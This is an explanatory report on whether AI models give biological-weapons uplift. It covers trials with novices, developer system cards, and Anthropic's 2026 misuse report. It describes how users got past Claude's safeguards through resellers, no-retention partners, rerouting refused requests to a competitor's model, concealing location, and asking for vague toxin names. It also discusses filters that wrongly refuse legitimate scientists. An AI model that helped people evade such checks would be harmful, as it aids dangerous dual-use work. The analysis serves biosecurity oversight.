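The virus escaped from Pirbright through a chance combination of a cracked drain, heavy rain and a muddy lorry, whereas someone who wants to misuse an AI model can look for weaknesses in its safeguards. A barrier that fails at random one time in a hundred stops 99% of single accidents, but a person who can make a hundred independent attempts against it has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Safeguards against misuse therefore have to detect and stop people who keep trying. Even physical laboratories are less able to prevent the deliberate removal of a virus than its accidental release. Spratt thought it very difficult to stop a determined insider from removing a virus, and his only evidence on whether this had happened was the absence of any sign of malice.

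Containing an AI model also differs from containing a virus. In 2007 the authorities could close the plant, repair the pipes, cull the infected herds and set up a ten-kilometre zone around the farms. A developer whose model runs only on its own computers is in some ways better off than Merial was, because it can change a safeguard for every user within hours. But once the model's parameters are public or stolen, copying them costs almost nothing and nobody can recall every copy, whereas an escaped virus will die out if it finds no more animals to infect.

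The hardest difference is that an AI model's part in an attack would be more difficult to prove. Scientists identified the Pirbright strain within a day and could connect it to a single site, because a virus's genes show its ancestry. They could not tell which of two neighbours on the site had released it, and the defendants used that doubt to avoid admitting anything, but farmers whose animals were infected recovered their losses without proving which neighbour was at fault. Advice from an AI model leaves no trace in a germ's genes. An investigator might find the conversations in a developer's records, if the attacker used a hosted service and the developer kept them. People injured in the attack would still have to prove that the answers made a difference and that the attacker could not have found the same facts in a library.

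## Trials that measured whether AI helps novices

Researchers can measure uplift by recruiting people with little training, letting some of them use AI, and comparing how well each group does the same work. In most of these trials, participants have produced written answers or plans. The largest published trial in a working laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and AI helped much less than the organisers had expected.

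### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial of large language models (LLMs), using the same design that medical researchers use to test new drugs. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

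The AI group could use the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that would normally block some biological answers. The organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the other group, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone had taken the same four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

The participants worked in the laboratory four hours a day for eight weeks, a total of 156 hours. They received safety training but no technical help. The task descriptions gave only the goal, so participants had to find a method, work out the equipment and pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. They started with a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid, then moved on to three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless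 virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together, the core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A fifth task was to measure genetic material.

Before the work began, the team publicly registered its main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Registration stops researchers from choosing the most favourable comparison afterwards. The team registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups and took them to assessors who did not know which group had made each one. The participants knew whether they had AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, paid for part of the work and had a representative on the advisory board. Funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

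### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, breaks down the success rates by task.

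| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. This is the trial's best evidence that AI helped with physical work, but it calls for some caution because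 researchers who make many comparisons should expect an occasional one to be significant by chance.

The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are far from independent, which makes them weaker evidence than they may seem. The steps come in sequence, so a group that gets ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead at each later step.

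Because so few people finished, the team added a Bayesian analysis, which pools the evidence from all the tasks and gives probabilities for the size of the effect. For a typical task of this kind, the best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42. There was a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the registered comparison, but several other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

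### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

If ten people with AI had finished instead of four, the AI group's rate would have been about twice the other group's, but the main result would still have been "no significant difference" (P of about 0.14 on the same test). With five completions in the group without AI, the AI group needed 13 for a significant difference, or roughly 2.6 times the rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

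The researchers chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. To detect a gap of that size, 150 participants would have been enough, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers had expected from pilot tests and experts' advice.

The confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for novices using mid-2025 models, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect.

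Even so, the result surprised people. Before it was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict it (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were so few of them that their median could easily have been different.

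The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the trial's result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. A modest revision seems right because the trial tested one type of user with one generation of models.

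### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects the public, since the AI group had plenty of information and still failed. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out which explanation was right. They focused on the DNA task, the only one where the AI group did worse.

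That task began with a choice that needed no manual skill. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that more people chose wrongly than the original records suggested. According to those records, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials and 56 of them asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which made the difficulty seem to be manual skill. But many of the 56 had also asked for incorrect pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four used a wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded at the bench, so the success rate among people who chose correctly was 41%, about double the original figure.

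The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have done the manual work more carefully. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. But the finding weakens the claim that a lack of manual skill stopped them, since close to half the people who asked for materials had gone wrong on a problem that a good model could have solved without any manual work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. Transcripts alone can't show how much more, because a novice still has to follow the better advice.

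SecureBio has also disputed that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic competence is common. They add that expert judgement, though hard to acquire, may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome.

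The trial partly supports this argument. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that specialists have long thought people learn from others in person. Yet 55% of the participants without AI grew cells successfully within a few weeks, with no teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the supplies provided.

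Active Site's participants worked alone, on separate tasks, at a small scale. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could replace the collective knowledge of an experienced team, which the plant at Stepnogorsk lacked.

### Larger gains at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biological problems to solve on a computer. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, was published in the same month as Active Site's. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The problems came from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. They ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming work, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

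Novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5%, while those with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, between three and four times as high. The headline figure, "4.16 times as accurate", is a ratio of odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On SecureBio's virology test, on which an OpenAI model beat 94% of experts, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. Experts averaged 22%.

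Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. These results show that AI can make up for missing training on such questions, but not how novices with AI would compare with experts who also had it.

AI models working alone often did better than novices who used AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices improved on the models' own results on only a few tests, most clearly on a set of open-ended questions. Much of the time, then, they made the answers worse, by asking poor questions or rejecting correct advice. A more practised user could presumably get better answers from the same model, which is a reason to treat the measured uplift as a low estimate for this kind of work.

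AI made no difference on one benchmark, a long design problem in virology. The organisers had given everyone the published paper that contained the key information. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the main advantage of AI, which is finding the right source. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result, so it is only weak evidence. If their explanation is right, much of the uplift on desk-based tasks comes from faster and better searching.

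A few individuals could have influenced the study's outcome, because ten people answered most of the written tests, each working on many questions with and without AI. A few participants also found answers online to some of the public questions.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current protections barely reduce misuse. But participants who mentioned no difficulty may never have encountered a safeguard, because they were answering test questions, many of which a developer might reasonably allow. A study of people who openly sought help with a weapon would test the safeguards more fairly, but it would be much harder to justify ethically.

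### Smaller trials and what reviews make of them

Before Active Site's trial, the published laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. The best documented is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), in which ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

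The researchers' observations were more informative than the count. In an early version of the experiment, a model that could handle video and speech gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The later text model avoided such errors, but its long, detailed answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like this should record in detail how people use AI at each stage, and should not make statistical significance their main aim. The notebooks from Active Site's trial later confirmed the value of detailed records. But policymakers need at least a range for the size of the effect, which descriptions of ten people cannot provide.

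*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of earlier studies that helps show how results have changed (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024, a randomised exercise in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without AI found no significant difference, and neither did a trial that Anthropic ran with 30 experts. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people wrote plans that scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times as high with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. The company found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory trial with eight people that same year. Chan and colleagues also interpret the literature as showing larger gains in digital analysis than in physical work.

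The change in written work is probably due partly to better models, but the studies also used different tasks, people and scoring, and several were too small to detect a moderate effect. It would therefore be a mistake to just count how many found uplift and how many did not. Two small studies may be consistent even if one finds nothing and the other finds a moderate gain.

### Why scores at a desk do not carry over to the bench

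A benchmark measures whether a model can answer a question that an expert has already put into clear technical language. A novice has to notice a problem, describe it, and recognise a useful reply. Participants in Active Site's trial often did not complete these steps. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, which the models could have examined. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

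Bad advice is also hard to spot. When Zhang and colleagues asked novices how sure they were of their answers, those who had AI and claimed complete certainty were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a written test can ruin a week's work in a laboratory, where later steps depend on earlier ones. As a hypothetical example, a ten-step procedure in which each step has a 90% chance of success works only 35% of the time, so a person following advice that would earn an excellent mark on a test would still usually fail.

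Some knowledge is easier to convey by demonstration than in text. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and the eighth week, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Better images, video and spoken guidance might help AI models convey more of this knowledge, although a model can still fail when it has no information about what is on the user's bench, as with the red buttons at Los Alamos.

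Real laboratory results are also messier than test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. The company said it did this because existing tests rely on charts and images that scientists had picked for publication, and so may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work. Such a test should predict usefulness in the laboratory better than older ones did, but it still measures the AI's performance rather than that of the person using it.

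Nobody can yet reliably predict the likely effect in the laboratory from a test score. The University of Virginia has received $3.4 million to study how well the two match, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Until such work produces an answer, a high score is a reason to run a trial but can't reliably take the place of one.

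### Whether help to trained people matters more

Many of the biosecurity specialists who talked to Transformer worried less about novices than about people who already have skills. The trials partly support this view, because most of what held novices back, such as asking poor questions, trusting the AI blindly and not knowing the equipment, would hinder a trained biologist much less.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who stresses that it tested only whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. Trials with experts will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and research on dangerous subjects needs closer supervision. The author wants pilot studies to start now.

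Hong and colleagues used Active Site's data to check whether prior biology experience changed how much AI helped in the cell task, and found no clear sign that it did. But they had recruited only people with very little experience, so the range was too narrow to show much about how training affects uplift.

The argument for worrying about novices is that untrained people far outnumber trained ones, so they can succeed more often in total even if each has a much smaller chance. Suppose 1,000 untrained people attempted something harmful, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and ten trained people attempted it with a 10% chance each. Each group would succeed once on average, and AI that doubled either group's chances would add one more success. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the result. Nobody knows the real numbers, but attacks have been so rare that both groups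 of would-be attackers must be small.

The example also shows why a ratio is a poor measure of danger. Someone whose chance of success rises tenfold from one in a million is still very unlikely to succeed, while an increase from 50% to 60% for a skilled team would be alarming. Active Site's most lasting contribution may be its figure for how people performed without AI. Before the trial, specialists disagreed widely about what novices could do with the internet alone, and without that baseline it was impossible to tell how much danger a "twofold uplift" implied.

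On present evidence, AI's help to trained people is a more pressing concern than its help to novices, but it has been measured less thoroughly. In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish a separate kind of evidence, on how scientists use the models in their actual work.

### What developers find with current models

Developers have since replaced all the models used in these trials. They have tested the newer ones themselves and publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a new model. These tests are more recent than any laboratory trial described here, but they mostly assess written work, involve few people, and are run by the company that wants to release the model.

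In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, biologists used AI to help them write a virology laboratory protocol. Every protocol contained at least one critical error. The average number of critical errors was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the still older Opus 4.5, so either progress was not steady or the trial was too small to measure it well.

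In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise with a beneficial aim. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If this holds up, a capable biologist with AI can move into an unfamiliar field far faster than before, which is the kind of uplift that concerns people who worry about AI helping experts. But the exercise had only six teams and no comparison group without AI, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' judgment.

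The same system card describes five teams that drew up plans for a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. The model proposed complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, was too optimistic at first, and occasionally made errors that would have been disastrous if uncaught. It scored 56% on SecureBio's virology test, two and a half times the expert average, but a high score on such a test evidently doesn't make a model reliable in a long project. Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and applied safeguards as if it could.

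For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic again gave teams of experts 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's findings that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and that no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one task, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the work in the time without AI. Their impressions are weaker evidence than the graders' scores, because participants in Active Site's trial misjudged how much AI helped or would have helped. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's next danger level, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would count as reaching that level.

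Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test run before the model's release in November. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using Beam and others using Kimi K3, another company's model, but did no laboratory work. Reflection reports that the sample was small, that one result was an outlier and that the difference between the groups was not significant. It concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the data cannot support that conclusion. Comparing two AI models may show whether the new one adds to the risk from the old one, but not how much either helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Also, a sample that small would probably show no significant difference even if a moderate one existed. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, which should provide better evidence.

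### How much precaution to ask for

If a repeat of Active Site's trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. As a rough estimate, the extra 0.4 percentage points amount to an expected loss of at least 400 lives or $4 billion that year. These forecasters had misjudged the first trial, and after seeing its result they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026. But even a one in ten chance that current models already allow 25% to succeed would mean an expected loss of about 40 lives or $400 million a year.

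That is enough to justify safeguards with substantial drawbacks, but a filter that blocked much of ordinary biology could easily do more harm than it prevented. Developers should therefore restrict the answers that would help most with dangerous work, and measure how often they mistakenly refuse legitimate scientists.

Companies also have to take precautions before a trial proves the danger. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to organise, and its author at METR notes that four new leading models appeared while it was running. Classifiers take months to build and improve. A company that waited for a laboratory trial to show a large effect would have models that dangerous in use before its safeguards were ready.

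Trials are not especially expensive. Active Site's cost $1.9 million, less than one widely used biology benchmark. A METR author proposes large trials about twice a year, paid for jointly by developers or run by government institutes, with quick tests of each new model in between. Skilled organisers are harder to find than money. The author accepts some extra risk between trials because a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls. A developer can't do that after an irreversible release, so it should produce stronger evidence before making one.

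Developers are in the best position to pay for this evidence, because they choose when to release a model and can change it. But they should not be the only ones who judge the evidence. A useful rule would require each company to state before a trial how large an effect would lead it to add safeguards, and then to publish the largest effect the trial would probably have missed. Active Site's main comparison could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

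## Anthropic's 2026 report on suspect biological research

Trials show what volunteers can do with AI on tasks set by researchers, but AI companies can also see some of what people use their models for in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of that activity was hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but one part of the report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

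These users were trained scientists, the group that uplift trials have studied least. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mainly at novices. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It did not name the institutions or countries because it does not assert that the scientists meant harm, and being identified could put them in danger.

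### The five cases

| Subject | User | Help from Claude | Model | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Researchers on a reseller's platform, with work planned at a military institute | None with the grant application; later, editing of research documents and code for the platform | Not named | Bans, action against the networks behind the platform, warnings to other AI companies and governments |
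| Bird flu | A researcher with credible institutional ties | Study planning, data analysis, editing | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Ban |
| Orthopoxviruses | One of more than a dozen customers behind a reseller's account | A complete grant application | Claude Opus 5 | Ban |
| Venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | Not named | Ban for use from an unsupported region |
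| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins, progress reports | Not named | Ban for use from an unsupported region |

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause severe pain for months. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the virus that causes it. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Anthropic was worried by the combination of the subject and the military institute, so it investigated further.

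The bird flu researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. The virus does not yet spread efficiently between people, but about half of the people with confirmed infections have died. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers guarded the stronger ones. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical. The plan was at a very early stage, though the group probably had samples of the virus. The case is the report's best evidence that safeguards limit what a determined expert can get. But Anthropic itself estimated how little Claude helped, and the researcher evidently found the weaker models useful enough to keep using them.

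One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. It concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The classifier let it through because the project was about weakening a virus, although Anthropic notes that the findings could also help someone trying to strengthen one. Writing the application that quickly does not show that the science was good or that a funder paid for it.

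The remaining two cases involved substances that cannot spread from person to person. The venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants. Venom is a reasonable place to look for drugs, and the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the GLP-1 drugs come from the venom of a lizard, the Gila monster. But some of the molecules in the catalogue cause paralysis. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. In both cases the classifier mostly did not intervene, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and experts working on new compounds were outside its scope.

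Anthropic banned these two accounts for using Claude from regions where it does not offer service. A scientist with an identical project in a supported country would not have broken that rule, so the bans do not show whether Anthropic considers the research itself unacceptable.

### A search of 30 days

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Gounder observes that the company did not say how many had such potential. If "most" means more than half, the number is at most about 17.

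The search is weak evidence of how common such research is among Claude's users in general, since Anthropic looked only at institutions it already distrusted. It published no comparison with universities in friendly countries, where a search of biology departments would surely turn up dual-use work as well. The count could also be too low, because it includes only activity that Anthropic could see and connect to these institutions.

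### Who could have acted in the chikungunya case

Anthropic saw the blocked application, including its connection to the military institute, and its investigators traced it to a platform that sold access to AI models. In May the company refused the request, closed accounts and warned others, but it could not see into the laboratory. The platform's operator was back within days of the bans, and within weeks was developing the platform again, with Claude writing much of the code. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents from it. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

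The platform was a deployer, although Anthropic had not authorised it. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Its developers were better placed than Anthropic to know who these scientists were, and could see their requests. The developers also had a commercial reason to overlook anything worrying, because their customers disliked refusals. They arranged for a model from one of Anthropic's competitors to receive the requests that Claude would refuse.

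Some of the platform's traffic reached Claude through businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the content of requests and answers is not available for later review. These partners could identify their customers and cut them off. Anthropic does not name the partners or say whether they knew who the end users were. The May bans closed the accounts Anthropic could find, but the platform's users were still reaching Claude afterward through such partners, a route that Anthropic had left open and that depended on its own contracts.

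The competitor that received the refused requests could see the questions but had no obvious way to know that another company's classifier had blocked them. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the competitor's model or say whether it answered. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies. A developer that received such a warning has less excuse for answering later requests than one that knew nothing.

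The researchers knew what they wanted to do, but some may not have known whose rules they were breaking. Someone who signs up with a reseller may never see the developer's terms. Anthropic alleges elsewhere in the report that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so those customers did not know which model they were using. Scientists may also be unaware of what their employer intends. Most of the thousands of researchers employed by the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

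The institute and the prospective funder had the most direct power over the research. The institute could refuse to host the experiments, and the funder could reject the application after reading the same plan that alarmed Anthropic. If their government wanted the research done, however, they had little reason to stop it, and Anthropic, a company in California, could not make them.

The platform could have prevented the problem most easily, but a duty on a business that hides from the developer would be hard to enforce. Realistically, the duty should fall on the no-retention partner, which has a contract with Anthropic, earns money from the traffic and can ask its customers who their own customers are. Anthropic can make asking a condition of the contract, so it shares the responsibility if the partner doesn't ask.

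### No-retention agreements and resellers

Organizations can have good reasons to want a model that keeps no record of their requests. A hospital has to protect its patients' details, and a drug company's unpublished compounds may be its most valuable property. An automatic filter can still screen each request as it arrives, without storing it.

Investigations are much harder without records. The chikungunya application was worrying on its own, but the venom research looked like a search for painkillers until someone considered it alongside the researcher's location and state support. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires retaining some data and knowing about the account holder and the institution.

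Under a no-retention agreement, the developer cannot review past exchanges, and nobody is responsible for doing so unless the contract assigns the task to the partner. To close this gap, the partner could keep the records and search them when the developer raises a concern. The developer could also exclude its most capable biological functions from these agreements, or store only the exchanges that a classifier flags and delete them after a fixed period. Storing only flagged exchanges would protect confidentiality best, but it would have missed most of the venom and toxin work because the classifier did not screen for it.

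The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic could read the application but had no direct relationship with its writer. Closing such an account cuts off every customer, including those with harmless projects, and the person who caused the concern can go to another reseller.

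Anthropic reports that the operators of these services often save conversations without their customers' knowledge or consent, and that some sell the conversations to AI companies as training data. An unknown middleman could therefore still have a scientist's questions about a dangerous virus even if every legitimate company in the chain had deleted them.

### What the cases reveal about intent

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in an interview for the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein added that gain-of-function research at a military institution was still concerning.

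Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens all circulate naturally somewhere and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military connection does not show that research is for weapons either, since the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases that endanger its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme.

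Concealment is the most suspicious feature of the cases, but it does almost nothing to distinguish weapons scientists from legitimate researchers. In a country where Anthropic offers no service, a cancer researcher has to hide their location to get access, just as a weapons scientist does. Koblentz said the concealment could point to a weapons programme or simply to scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers bypassing a ban to get the help that American and European colleagues already have.

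Two details are stronger evidence. In the venom case, Anthropic cites international compliance assessments that raise concerns about that country's work on the same class of toxins. These are closer to the outside evidence Koblentz asks for, though they concern the country rather than this researcher. The second detail is the toxin researcher's instruction to be vague, which goes beyond hiding a location. It could still have an ordinary explanation, such as protecting unpublished results from rivals, and Anthropic does not rule one out.

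The cases are also weak evidence about uplift. Nobody can compare these scientists with similar ones who had no AI, and Anthropic does not show that Claude's help changed what happened in any laboratory. The cases establish only that trained scientists with state connections broke the company's rules to seek Claude's help with dual-use work, and that some of them got it.

### How others read the report

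Much of the coverage claimed more than Anthropic had. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, said the 30-day search had found about 35 efforts with potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic had called most of them ordinary. The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also mentioned Iran-linked cases, although the article makes clear that these were separate.

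Many of the headlines use the word "blocked", which is also misleading. The classifier blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. In the other three cases, Claude did most or all of what the scientists asked before Anthropic closed the accounts.

Two former US officials read the report before publication, and both took a darker view than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that it showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors were secretly using AI to make dangerous pathogens. The published cases do not establish either claim, though Weber and Monarez may have been drawing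 on knowledge from their government careers.

David Stiefel, who works on biological policy at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed the evidence in a debate that often relies on hypotheticals. In the organization's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he urged readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact to them. Yet he also wrote that there was now clear evidence that some people would try to misuse AI. For the biological cases, that claim assumes an answer to the question Anthropic left open.

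Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for detecting the activity and publishing it. In a post that Gounder quotes, he wrote that the bad news was that "those efforts were voluntary". He considered it worse that no US policy required developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made the same complaint and called on Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI, such as creating biological weapons. Such a ban would punish people who set out to make a weapon, but it would not have helped Anthropic decide about these five accounts, because the difficulty was knowing what the scientists intended.

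Governments said little in public about the biological cases. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" on 14 September, but its spokesperson was answering a question about an essay by Dario Amodei, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The day before, President Trump had played down calls for the government to slow AI development. CNN asked DeepSeek and the Chinese authorities for comment on the wider report, and Moonshot declined to comment. Anthropic did not name the competitor in the chikungunya case, so no company had a specific public accusation to answer.

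### Anthropic's own interest

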